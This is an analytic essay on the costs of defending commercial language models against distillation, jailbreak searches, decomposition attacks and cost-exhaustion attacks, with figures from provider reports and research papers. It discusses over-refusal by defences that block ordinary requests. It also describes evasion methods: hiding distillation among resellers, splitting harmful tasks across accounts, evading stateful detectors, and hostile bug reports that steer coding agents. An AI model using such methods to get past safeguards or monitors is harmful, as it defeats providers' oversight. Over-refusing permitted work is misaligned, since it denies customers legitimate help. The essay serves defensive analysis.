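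Anthropic also restricts the transfer of reasoning from its advanced models to weaker ones with fewer safeguards, and has improved the classifiers that detect distillation. Yang reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts and considers the new system about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to make biological weapons.

The main claim for these measures comes from Anthropic. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", a drop of 90 to 99 percent. The figure covers only reasoning tokens, so it doesn't show that distillers collect fewer ordinary answers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. If a campaign switched to a method Anthropic doesn't notice, the count would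 fall even though the extraction continued. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and distillers had had little time to adapt.

The effect on price depends on why the total fell. If bans and failed queries drove some distillers away, those who remain might pay no more per example than before. If distillers send as many queries as before but get a tenth or a hundredth of the reasoning, each example costs 10 to 100 times as much. An example with 5,000 output tokens, which costs 20 cents at Fable 5.2's price, would then cost $2 to $20. The 1,000 examples that Muennighoff and colleagues used to train their student model would cost $2,000 to $20,000 instead of $200, which a serious company could easily pay. A set of 800,000, as many as DeepSeek collected for its small models, would cost $1.6 million to $16 million instead of $160,000. Even a 99 percent reduction is therefore a much better defence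 against bulk copying than against someone who needs a few well-chosen examples.

### Making the answers less useful to copy

Providers can also reduce the value of what copiers buy by returning only a summary of a model's reasoning. Some models now return even less. Claude Haiku 5.5 omits the text of its reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary, though Anthropic still charges for the reasoning.

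Hiding the reasoning works only if customers can't get the model to write it out again in its answer, so Anthropic's classifiers look for requests to do that. Many harmless programs contain such requests. Developers used to improve a model's answers by telling it to think in a separate section first, and some still have their software record the reasoning next to each result. Either instruction can now cause a block, and no other Claude model takes over in these cases, so the developer has to change the prompt. Customers can still ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind an answer, which is enough for many purposes.

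Antidistillation sampling leaves the text visible but makes it worse training material. A model normally picks each token at random, favouring the likelier ones. With this technique, it picks according to an adjusted score:

**score = log P(token) + λ × damage**

P is the probability the model gives to the token, and damage is an estimate of how much training on that token would harm a student model. The provider estimates this using a small stand-in for the student. When λ is zero, the model writes normally. As λ rises, it increasingly chooses tokens that look plausible but would make the student worse if it trained on them.

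Honest customers read the same text, so a higher λ can also make the model less accurate or its reasoning harder to follow. The technique harms customers least when the provider applies it only to the reasoning. If the provider already hides the reasoning, only the final answer is left to alter, and customers care most about that. A copier could respond by testing each answer and discarding the bad ones. Computers can do much of that testing in programming and mathematics, so the copier might avoid some of the damage by buying more answers.

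## Can providers spot a campaign among ordinary traffic?

Rate limits, fees and hidden reasoning are a burden on every customer. If a provider knew which accounts belonged to a campaign, it could ban only those. But most safeguards check one query at a time, and a single query from a campaign often looks harmless.

### What a single query can't show

Anthropic gives an example prompt that resembles those it has seen from distillers. The prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning, a request any business might make. It becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

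Other kinds of misuse can also be hard to tell from ordinary traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio that had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, in about 2.36 million messages over two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

Campaign-level detection looks for patterns across many queries and accounts. Some of these patterns are in the queries. Someone hunting for a jailbreak may send thousands of versions of one prompt and have most of them blocked. Anthropic reports that one AI lab sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the lab then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

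Other patterns link the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Anthropic took this as a sign that DeepSeek was spreading the work evenly among them. Accounts may also share network addresses, or switch to a new model within a day of its release, as nearly half of MiniMax's traffic did.

The UK AI Security Institute recommends this kind of monitoring based on its own jailbreak searches. It found that defences that check one interaction at a time are hard to secure against such a search, but that the repeated blocks its searches triggered would probably have got an ordinary account banned.

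### A million false alarms a day

Suppose a provider handles a billion queries a day and one in 100,000 is hostile. Its classifier flags 95 percent of the hostile queries and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Queries a day | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Harmless | 999,990,000 | 999,990 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000,000** | **1,009,490** |

More than 99 percent of the flags are wrong, with about 105 false alarms for every correct flag. Hostile queries are so rare that even a classifier with a small error rate flags far more harmless queries than hostile ones. Catching every hostile query would hardly change the proportion of wrong flags. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 harmless queries.

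The general rule is

**odds after a flag = odds before × (catch rate / false positive rate)**

In the example, a flag multiplies the odds that a query is hostile by 950, but those odds start at about 1 to 100,000, so they rise to only 1 to 105.

The harm from wrongly flagging honest customers depends on how the provider responds. If it bans every flagged account, it will soon have banned most of its customers. If it blocks only the flagged query, an honest customer loses one answer in a thousand, which many would tolerate.

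### Adding up the evidence

Flags become much more informative when the provider counts them by account. Suppose the billion queries come from 10 million accounts that send 100 each, and that 100 of these accounts send all the hostile queries. If false alarms occur at random, a ban after a given number of flags in one day has these results:

| Flags before a ban | Harmless accounts banned | Hostile accounts banned |
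| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 952,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 46,400 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 100 |
| 4 | 36 | 100 |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | 100 |

With a threshold of five, almost every ban is correct, even though the classifier is the same one that was wrong 99 percent of the time.

False alarms cluster in certain accounts. A biology laboratory, for example, may trigger a biology classifier every day. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to such a laboratory and has 5 percent of its harmless queries flagged. The average false positive rate across all accounts can still be 0.1 percent, but about 5,600 of these 10,000 laboratory accounts will reach five flags in a day, so the provider will ban 56 laboratories for every attacker.

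In this example, the provider could raise the threshold to 20 flags, which almost no laboratory would reach, while the hostile accounts would average 95. But if an attacker sends five hostile queries a day from each account along with 95 harmless ones, each account will average just under five flags, about as many as a laboratory. Resellers' shared accounts routinely carry such mixtures.

The provider then needs other evidence. It can treat each signal like a flag, dividing the signal's frequency among hostile accounts by its frequency among harmless ones. If 80 percent of hostile accounts and 20 percent of harmless ones switch to a new model on release day, the switch multiplies the odds by only 4. Suppose that heavy use from the first day multiplies them by 50, and paying with a card from a banned account by 2,000. These figures are invented to show how much signals can differ. Together,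 the three signals raise the odds that an account is hostile from 1 in 100,000 to 4 to 1. Without the card, the odds would be 1 to 500.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the signals are independent. A start-up that has just launched a product might open an account, use its whole allowance on the first day and want the newest model, all because of the launch. The provider would then be counting one fact more than once.

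### How bans set the number of accounts

If a provider bans an account after k flags and flags a share d of the campaign's queries, an account lasts for k / d queries on average. A campaign of N queries therefore needs about

**N × d / k**

accounts. If each account costs a dollars, bans add a × d / k to the cost of every query. The next table applies this to a million queries, with a ban after five flags.

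| Share of queries flagged | Queries per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $30 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 5 | 190,000 | $190,000 | $5.7 million |
| 10% | 50 | 20,000 | $20,000 | $600,000 |
| 1% | 500 | 2,000 | $2,000 | $60,000 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 200 | $200 | $6,000 |

Bans therefore raise costs much more for jailbreak hunters than for distillers. If the provider had flagged half of the 660,000 queries in the UK AI Security Institute's search of Anthropic's system, an outsider running the same search would have needed 66,000 accounts. At $1 each, the accounts would have cost $66,000, or 200 times the $330 cost of the search. A distiller whose questions look like a programmer's might have only one query in a hundred flagged, which would add 0.2 cents to the cost of each query.

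The bottom row describes a campaign that the classifier can't tell from ordinary traffic. If flags never expired, an honest customer with 100 queries a day would also reach five flags after about 50 days. So a provider has to let old flags expire, which allows a patient sender to keep each account by using it slowly.

The delay before a ban matters too. 许 reports that Anthropic banned some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, accounts averaged about 860 queries a day. At that rate, an account would send about 72 queries in two hours, so a million queries would take some 14,000 accounts. But if an account on Anthropic's Start tier sent short queries to Fable 5.2 as fast as the limits allow, it would reach its $500 monthly limit in under two hours, and about 27 such accounts could send a million queries. Quick bans are therefore much more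 effective if new accounts have low limits.

Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen API key for about three weeks. The key belonged to a real customer, so there was no suspicious new account to notice.

Banning accounts one by one also fails when each sends too few queries to reach five flags, as most accounts probably did in July's campaign against OpenAI. To stop such a campaign, the provider has to recognise that the accounts belong together and pool their flags. It may then group unrelated users by mistake, such as people who share a university network.

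### Research on query histories

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) used the number of accounts as a measure of security, years before the big distillation campaigns. They studied attacks on models that label pictures, in which the attacker looks for a tiny change that makes the model mislabel a picture. Finding one usually takes thousands of queries with almost the same image.

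Their defence is stateful, meaning it stores earlier queries. It converts each picture into a list of 256 numbers that should change little if someone rotates or brightens the picture. It then measures the average distance between a new picture and the 50 most similar ones from the same account. If that distance is too small, the provider cancels the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1 percent of ordinary pictures.

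One standard attack took an average of 325,200 queries and would have used up 6,377 accounts. Another took 14,720 queries and would have used up 288 accounts. In both cases an account lasted about 51 queries, which is as fast as this defence can react, since it needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison. The researchers then designed attacks to evade their own defence. The best of these succeeded 76 percent of the time and still used up 97 accounts.

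Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows when the next query will cause a ban and wants to keep a single account. If the provider stores queries for 100 hours, the attacker can avoid a ban by waiting for old queries to expire, but the best attack then takes more than a year. If the provider instead stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones with random images. At Google's image recognition prices at the time, that would raise the cost of the attack from about $20 to $1,500.

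*Blacklight* (2020), a rival proposal, objects that this detector flags only a small share of an attack's queries because it resets after each detection. Someone with enough accounts can carry on. The objection is fair, but so is Chen and colleagues' reply that accounts cost money. At $1 each, 97 accounts would cost too little to stop many people who badly wanted a picture mislabelled. At $30 each, they would cost $2,910.

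*PRADA* (2018) applied a similar idea to model extraction. It measures the distances between a customer's queries and raises an alarm if they stop following the bell curve typical of harmless use. In one test, hiding 6,680 useful queries from it took another 41,160 dummy queries, which raised the total about sevenfold. However, *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to several newer kinds of extraction. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that attackers who adapt have also evaded detectors that rely on similarity, including Blacklight, and proposes looking at the order of the model's answers as well.

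It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Chen and colleagues tested their defence only on images 32 pixels wide. A jailbreak hunter who keeps altering one prompt behaves rather like the attacker in their study. A distiller has less reason to send similar queries, since near-duplicates make poor training data. Even so, Anthropic found highly repetitive structures in distillers' prompts, perhaps because the distillers generated them from templates.

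### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Some attackers split a harmful task into only a few requests that each look innocent and then combine the answers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) uses the example of someone who wants a remote job under a false identity. A model might refuse to help with the whole scheme, but it will write a cover letter for one user and answer an interview question for another. The attacker can do the rest with a weaker model that has no safeguards.

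In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether a provider can stop an attacker who splits a task across several accounts if the provider can't tell which accounts belong to the same person. Suppose a task requires answers A, B and C, and three accounts each ask for one. The accounts may belong to one attacker or to three strangers. The provider sees the same queries from the same accounts either way, so any detector must treat both cases alike. Better analysis of the text doesn't help, because nothing in the text shows who will put the answers together.

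If honest people ask for A, B and C from established accounts while attackers use new ones, the provider may still be able to defend itself by distrusting newcomers. If honest newcomers ask for the same things, it can't block the attackers without also blocking those newcomers. Even in the first case, the defence fails once attackers can try again after a block. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the provider may block only a small, fixed share of harmless requests, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100 percent as the number of retries grows.

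Researchers tested ten defences on 91 tasks that models refuse when asked directly. Together the tasks require 365 different pieces of work, and the researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. Each defence was allowed to block at most 1 percent of those harmless requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. All ten either let the attacks through or exceeded these limits, including one that knew exactly which piece each request would supply. On kinds of task that the defences hadn't seen before, at least 99 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

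The limits on wrongful blocking were loose by commercial standards. At a billion queries a day, 0.5 percent means 5 million harmless queries blocked, five times as many as in the earlier example. But the experiment also favoured the attackers, because the researchers chose only tasks whose pieces would each pass individually, and the attackers could always get a new identity.

Sun and colleagues list several possible remedies, including a cost for new identities, reliable ways to link accounts, and control over how people use the answers. I expect a cost to work poorly here.

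The tasks average four pieces each, so even with a separate $30 account for every piece, an attacker would pay only about $120 per attempt. Buying accounts at that rate would ruin a distiller who sends millions of queries, but someone with one harmful task to finish could easily afford it.

### A theoretical limit

Karchmer proved a different limit in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). An observational defence tries to detect extraction from the distribution of a customer's queries. It is complete if harmless customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches anyone who tries to reverse-engineer the model. The theorem covers models equivalent to a decision tree of manageable size, which reaches its answer through a series of simple tests. If a common assumption in cryptography holds, no efficient defence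 for these models can be sound while meeting a basic form of completeness.

The assumption concerns a puzzle called learning parity with noise, in which the solver has to work out a secret string of ones and zeros from many clues. Each clue gives a selection of the digits and whether it contains an odd or even number of ones, but some of the clues are wrong. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method solves large puzzles of this kind. Karchmer needs the stronger assumption that even methods given much more time fail. On that assumption, Karchmer constructs extraction attacks that get past every efficient observational defence.

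The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but particular detectors can still be useful. The theorem concerns decision trees rather than chatbots, and real distillers often make mistakes that the attacker in the proof doesn't, such as paying for many accounts with the same card.

Karchmer also shows how a guarantee could work for other models. If a defence forces everyone to query like an ordinary customer, and nobody can feasibly learn the model from ordinary queries, the model is safe. This is of little use to language model providers, because distillers learn a great deal from ordinary questions.

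### How Anthropic identified the February campaigns

Finding a campaign and naming the company behind it require different evidence. Anthropic says it attributed the three February campaigns with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata (information sent with a query besides its text) and details of the senders' infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

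The evidence varied between campaigns. Anthropic used metadata to trace DeepSeek's campaign to particular researchers there. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to link. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's public product plans, and found the campaign early enough to watch it until MiniMax released the model being trained.

Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. A link to named staff or a match with a product schedule would be fairly strong evidence. Network addresses and shared accounts are weaker evidence, because several companies may use the same reseller. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the accounts that Alibaba used. Attributing all the traffic from those accounts to one company would have been partly wrong about both who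 was responsible and how large the campaign was.

The same campaign shows how little a mass ban can achieve. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Replacing the banned accounts at $1 each would have cost about $5,000.

### Traffic spread over several providers

A sender can also divide a campaign among providers. If each provider bans an account after five flags, a sender who draws 12 flags loses two accounts at a single provider, but none if the flags are split evenly among three. Each provider then sees only a third of the traffic, which makes similar queries and coordinated timing harder to notice.

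The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese AI companies deliberately spread their traffic in this way and use software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. Some routes run through aggregators, which sell many companies' models through a single service and automatically obscure information about the user. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that OpenAI also told a congressional committee in February 2026 that distillers were using third parties to hide where accounts came from.

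Even the traffic to one company's models may be split across several platforms. Customers can reach Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and Anthropic found resellers' networks that used both its own API and cloud platforms. The agencies recommend that model providers, cloud companies and aggregators compare their observations, but this would help only with campaigns that leave some trace in common across their services.

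### Privacy and mistaken suspicion

To detect a campaign, a provider must keep records of what its customers do. Chen and colleagues warned that storing queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, and their defence reduced it by keeping a short numerical summary of each submitted picture. A language model provider investigating a suspected campaign will probably need the text of the queries as well. Some business customers have agreements that the provider will keep none of their queries, and Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements among the ways state-linked researchers evade its controls.

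Linking accounts is intrusive in another way, because if Anthropic can use request metadata to trace individual researchers at DeepSeek, it could presumably identify many honest customers too. Stronger identity checks would make linking more reliable, but Sun and colleagues note that they also reduce access and privacy.

Safety researchers are especially likely to look like attackers. FAR.AI's test of four models used 240,000 queries in its first stage, many of them disguised harmful requests. If providers flagged half of the 240,000 queries and banned accounts after five flags, a tester would need 24,000 accounts. The UK AI Security Institute avoided this problem because its accounts were exempt from bans. An independent researcher without such an exemption may have to choose between running a smaller test and losing an account.

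Heavy users face a similar risk. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for subscribers whose usage is unusually high for what they pay, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and traffic on the scale of a large business. All three descriptions also fit a small company whose product suddenly becomes popular. Action against a reseller's account can also affect its customers. One account that Anthropic investigated over a virus research proposal turned out to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers.

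Mistaken bans could affect many people. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all kinds of violations between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). If one ban in a hundred was mistaken, 14,500 account holders wrongly lost access in those six months.

A provider can reduce the harm by matching the penalty to the strength of the evidence. 许 reports that Anthropic sets tighter limits for accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning. A customer can recover from a mistaken limit more easily than from a mistaken ban. The American agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. That seems a poor choice when the evidence is weak, because an honest customer would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies say distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so they may notice the change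 before an honest customer does.

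## What does defence cost, and who pays?

An attacker pays only for their own queries, but a provider has to screen everyone's. If one query in 100,000 is hostile, as in the earlier example, the provider checks 99,999 harmless queries for every hostile one. In general,

**screening cost per hostile query = screening cost per query / hostile share of traffic**

The provider spends more per attack when attacks are rarer. But an attacker who sends ten times as many queries pays ten times as much, while the provider's screening bill hardly changes.

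Screening is only part of what defence costs:

| Cost | Grows with | Who bears it first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing for classifiers | All traffic | Provider |
| Wrongly refused requests | Harmless traffic | Honest customers |
| Delay | All traffic | Anyone waiting for an answer |
| Staff who review flags | Flags, most of them false | Provider |
| Red teaming (paying people to attack the system) | New models and safeguards | Provider |
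| Computing for hostile queries | Hostile traffic | Provider, deployer or owner of a stolen key |

A provider can pass its share on through higher prices, so honest customers may end up paying for most of the defence.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more about these costs than most companies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers for Claude, one for the customer's question and one for the answer. Anthropic wrote a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it. When a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

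With classifiers, the model refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14 percent without them. The classifiers also increased the share of traffic the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3.8 million extra refusals a day at a billion daily queries. They added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. If Anthropic raised Fable 5.2's price in proportion, a million short queries would cost about $3,200 more than the current $13,600.

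In the paper's best-known result, red teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. That prototype refused far more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues relied on automated tests to evaluate the version whose costs they published.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Some jailbreaks got past these two classifiers because each read only the question or only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with one exchange classifier that reads both together. Red teamers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query, but the new classifier needed 50 percent more computing than the pair.

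The researchers then put a classifier that needs less computing in front of the original one. The new classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the original, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't by itself block the customer's answer, so the first stage can raise many more false alarms.

If the cheap check costs c₁ per request, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share p of requests goes on to the expensive one, the expected cost per request is

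**c₁ + p × c₂**

In Anthropic's first two-stage system, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed about 10 percent of traffic on to it. The expected cost of the system was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the expensive classifier on all traffic. The cheap classifier accounted for 77 percent of the system's cost, so passing on fewer requests would have saved little.

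The January 2026 version uses a linear probe as its first check. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would take 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

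The probe passes on 5.5 percent of traffic. Anthropic doesn't say what the expensive classifier costs per request, but its other figures are consistent with about 15 percent of the computing that the guarded model uses. On that assumption, the three designs compare as follows:

| Design | Cheap check | Share passed on | Expected cost, as a share of the model's computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
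| Expensive classifier on everything | None | 100% | 15% |
| Small classifier first | 5% | 10% | 6.5% |
| Probe first | Almost 0 | 5.5% | 0.8% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1 percent if the system guards Claude Opus 4. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage to a small model such as Haiku, because the model itself needs less computing. The two-stage design accounts for only part of the saving since 2025, because a newer compute-heavy classifier and better software cut the added computing to about a third on their own.

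A short query to Fable 5.2 costs 1.36 cents at list price. If all of that went to computing, a screening overhead of 0.8 percent would cost about 0.011 cents per request. If one query in 100,000 were hostile, Anthropic would spend about $11 on screening for each hostile query, while the attacker would pay at most 0.16 cents for a short query that was blocked. At the 2025 overhead of 23.7 percent, Anthropic would spend $322 on screening for each hostile query.

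Other companies use similar designs. OpenAI uses a fast filter to detect whether a conversation is about biology, and runs a more expensive classifier only if it is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, which quickly rejected most of the image and used more computing only on the doubtful parts.

The weakness of a two-stage system is that an attack missed by the lightweight check never reaches the more compute-intensive classifier. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, tested a different kind of defence on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, first on every query and then only on queries selected by a small model. Applying the defence to every query raised refusals of harmless requests from 11 to 77 percent, while applying it selectively kept them at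 11 percent. Selective use still cut the success rate of one type of jailbreak, which the small model nearly always recognised, from 89 to 10 percent. The small model missed most jailbreaks of another type, so their success rate fell only from 49 to 42 percent, whereas applying the defence to every query would have cut it to 13 percent.

### Refusals after the redesign

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

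| System | Computing, relative to the oldest | Share of real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier first | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic describes the newest system's 0.05 percent refusal rate as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. Most of that drop came before the redesign. The oldest system in the table, which also has separate classifiers, refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the newest one. The 0.05 percent comes from a month-long trial in which the newest system classified real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background.

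The evidence that the newest system is harder to break than the oldest is also fairly weak. If the two were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15 percent of the time. Still, matching the oldest system's resistance with a thirtieth of the computing would be a considerable improvement.

Wrong refusals now probably cost more than the computing used for screening. At a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, a million queries produce about 500 refusals, presumably nearly all of harmless requests. If each wastes one minute of a customer's time at $50 an hour, the loss is about $420. Screening the same million queries would cost at most about $110 in the Fable example. The provider pays for the computing but customers bear the loss from wrong refusals, so a provider that considered only its own costs might save on computing and refuse too many requests.

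### What other published defences cost

Many published defences add far more delay and energy use. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of them on six open models. The largest increases came from SmoothLLM, which has the model answer several altered copies of each query. On a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, it more than quintupled both delay and energy use.

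The next table shows results for Mistral-7B, one of the six models. Perplexity filtering rejects queries to which a language model assigns low probability. Llama Guard is a separate model that checks the answer, and Self-Defend has the model examine the request before answering.

| Defence | Ordinary queries refused | Harmful queries accepted | School maths problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
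| None | 2.0% | 28.0% | 55% |
| Perplexity filter | 43.3% | 27.5% | 55% |
| Llama Guard | 2.0% | 25.5% | 55% |
| Self-Defend | 67.7% | 1.0% | 1% |
| SmoothLLM | 3.5% | 27.5% | 44% |

Self-Defend stopped nearly all harmful requests but could make a model almost useless. The damage varied greatly between models. With Self-Defend, Llama refused only 4.4 percent of ordinary queries and solved as many maths problems as before. Llama Guard did not reduce performance in maths, but it cut Llama's accuracy on health questions from 53 to 15 percent.

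The paper recommends perplexity filtering as the safest default for general assistants because it takes little compute and preserves accuracy. This advice is odd because the filter refused more than 40 percent of ordinary queries on each of the six models and stopped hardly any harmful ones. The test also put SmoothLLM and the filter at a disadvantage, because they were designed to stop jailbreaks and the harmful requests in the test were plainly worded.

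### Delay, reviewers and red teams

Even a short delay becomes expensive when it affects every query. If a check delayed each answer by a tenth of a second, people waiting for a million answers would lose 28 hours in total, worth about $1,400 at $50 an hour. The true cost is probably much lower, because many queries come from programs with nobody waiting. Anthropic checks answers while the model writes them, so customers can start reading at once.

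Having people review every flag is far too expensive. The classifier in the earlier example flagged about a million queries a day. If each took five minutes to review, the provider would need more than 10,000 full-time reviewers, at a cost of $4.2 million a day.

A language model can do some of this work. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on network intrusion alerts in three simulations. Gemini 4 reviewed what an earlier detection stage had flagged and removed 56 to 75 percent of the false alarms without discarding any real attacks. It cost about $2 for two simulated days, or roughly 1.2 cents per call. At that price, reviewing a million flags would cost about $12,000. If the result carried over to chatbots, between 250,000 and 440,000 false alarms would remain, still too many for people to read. A provider would have to save human reviewers for accounts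 it was about to ban.

Red teaming costs about the same however many customers a provider has. Anthropic's testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest classifiers. At $50 an hour, that comes to $87,000 before any rewards for successful attacks. Spread over a month, this would be 0.0003 cents per query for a company with a billion queries a day, and 0.3 cents for one with a million. The higher figure is far more than the cost of computing for the classifiers.

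### Attacks on the deployer's bill

A big provider can absorb the computing for 10,000 hostile queries a day, but a small deployer may not be able to. The success of a cost-exhaustion attack depends on the ratio

**cost to the victim / cost to the attacker**

A sender who pays the provider's list price can't cost the provider much more than they spend just by using tokens, because the price presumably covers the computing. On a deployer's free public chatbot, the sender pays nothing for the tokens.

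Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot runs on Fable 5.2. Each request contains 2,000 tokens of instructions from the shop and a 200-token message from the visitor, and the answer takes 1,000 tokens. The shop pays 5.8 cents per message, or about $2,300 for 40,000 messages. The sender can reuse the same few questions and needs only some rented internet addresses, which cost about $2 at the price assumed earlier. The shop therefore spends more than 1,000 times as much as the sender, leaving out the sender's labour. With Haiku 5.5, the shop would pay $29, or about 14 times as much as the sender, so a cheaper model is a good defence if it can do the job.

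Agents that do long tasks for strangers are even more exposed. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) studied software that reads bug reports from the public and tries to fix the code. They used a small open model to write 51 hostile reports, some meant to waste the system's effort and others to introduce security flaws. The system did what the attacker wanted for 46 of them.

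| Step | Average cost per report |
| --- | --- |
| Generating a hostile report | $0.0003 |
| Screening a report with the best single filter | $0.0027 |
| Having the agent process a report | $0.87 |

Screening a report cost nine times as much as generating one, and the filter caught only 47 percent of hostile reports. Processing a report cost nearly 3,000 times as much as generating one. The owner also has to screen honest reports, so if one report in 100 is hostile, the owner spends 27 cents on screening for each hostile report, about 900 times what the attacker spent to generate it.

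Screening could still save the owner money. Each hostile report costs 87 cents to process, and the filter stops nearly half of them, so it saves an average of 41 cents per hostile report. That covers the cost of screening everything if at least one report in about 150 is hostile. The calculation leaves out honest reports the filter wrongly rejects and the damage from bad code, which could cost far more than the computing.

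### Making other customers wait

An attacker can also harm a service by slowing it down. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on their own servers with open models and found that older attacks, which provoke extremely long answers, barely slowed the service for other users. Modern serving software starts a new request as soon as any other finishes, so a long answer occupies one place without holding up the whole queue. Even when 50 to 75 percent of requests were hostile, other users waited at most about 6 percent longer for an answer to begin.

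The researchers' own attack instead exhausts the memory that all users of a server share. On one model, it raised the average wait for the first token from 0.15 to 36 seconds, and the attacker's tokens cost 42 cents. The most expensive of the older attacks cost $1.18 and had no effect on the wait. If 100 people each waited an extra 36 seconds, they would lose an hour in total, worth $50 at the usual rate, or about 120 times what the attacker spent.

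These figures are for small models on a single graphics processor with default settings, and a large provider would be much harder to slow down. The same attack failed on a server that spread the model over eight processors, but most operators would consider that a lot of spare capacity to pay for. A per-customer memory quota costs less, though it works only if the operator can tell when several accounts belong to one customer. The operator can also let short requests overtake long ones that are waiting for memory, but people with long documents may then wait much longer.

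Hard limits on output length also work. The attacker spent $3.73 on a version of Llama that tends to stop early, but didn't make other users wait longer. Wang and colleagues doubt that such limits are a good long-term solution, because customers increasingly want models to handle very long texts.

### Output limits, caching and spending caps

A furniture shop has less use for long answers, and limiting them to 300 tokens would cut the cost of the 40,000 hostile messages from $2,304 to $1,184. The provider can also cache the shop's instructions, storing them after processing them once and charging less for each reuse. If cached text cost a tenth of the normal price, the bill would fall further, to about $610. The shop could also cache complete answers to common questions and pay the provider nothing when someone repeats one, though a sender could avoid this by varying the wording. Both kinds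 of caching also save money on honest visitors, so they may be worth having even without an attack.

Rate limits can prevent most of the loss when somebody steals a key. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a developer reports that someone used their key to send more than a billion requests to Google in about a month. Google's limits rejected 99 percent of them. Google doesn't normally charge for rejected requests, but the rest cost $6,909. At the same average price, a billion successful requests would have cost about $690,000.

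Without a low limit, the bill can grow large before the owner notices. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a small software business that normally spent $180 a month and received a bill for that amount after 48 hours. The thief probably wanted the output and wasn't trying to run up the bill. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that Google's representative said customers are responsible for securing their own keys.

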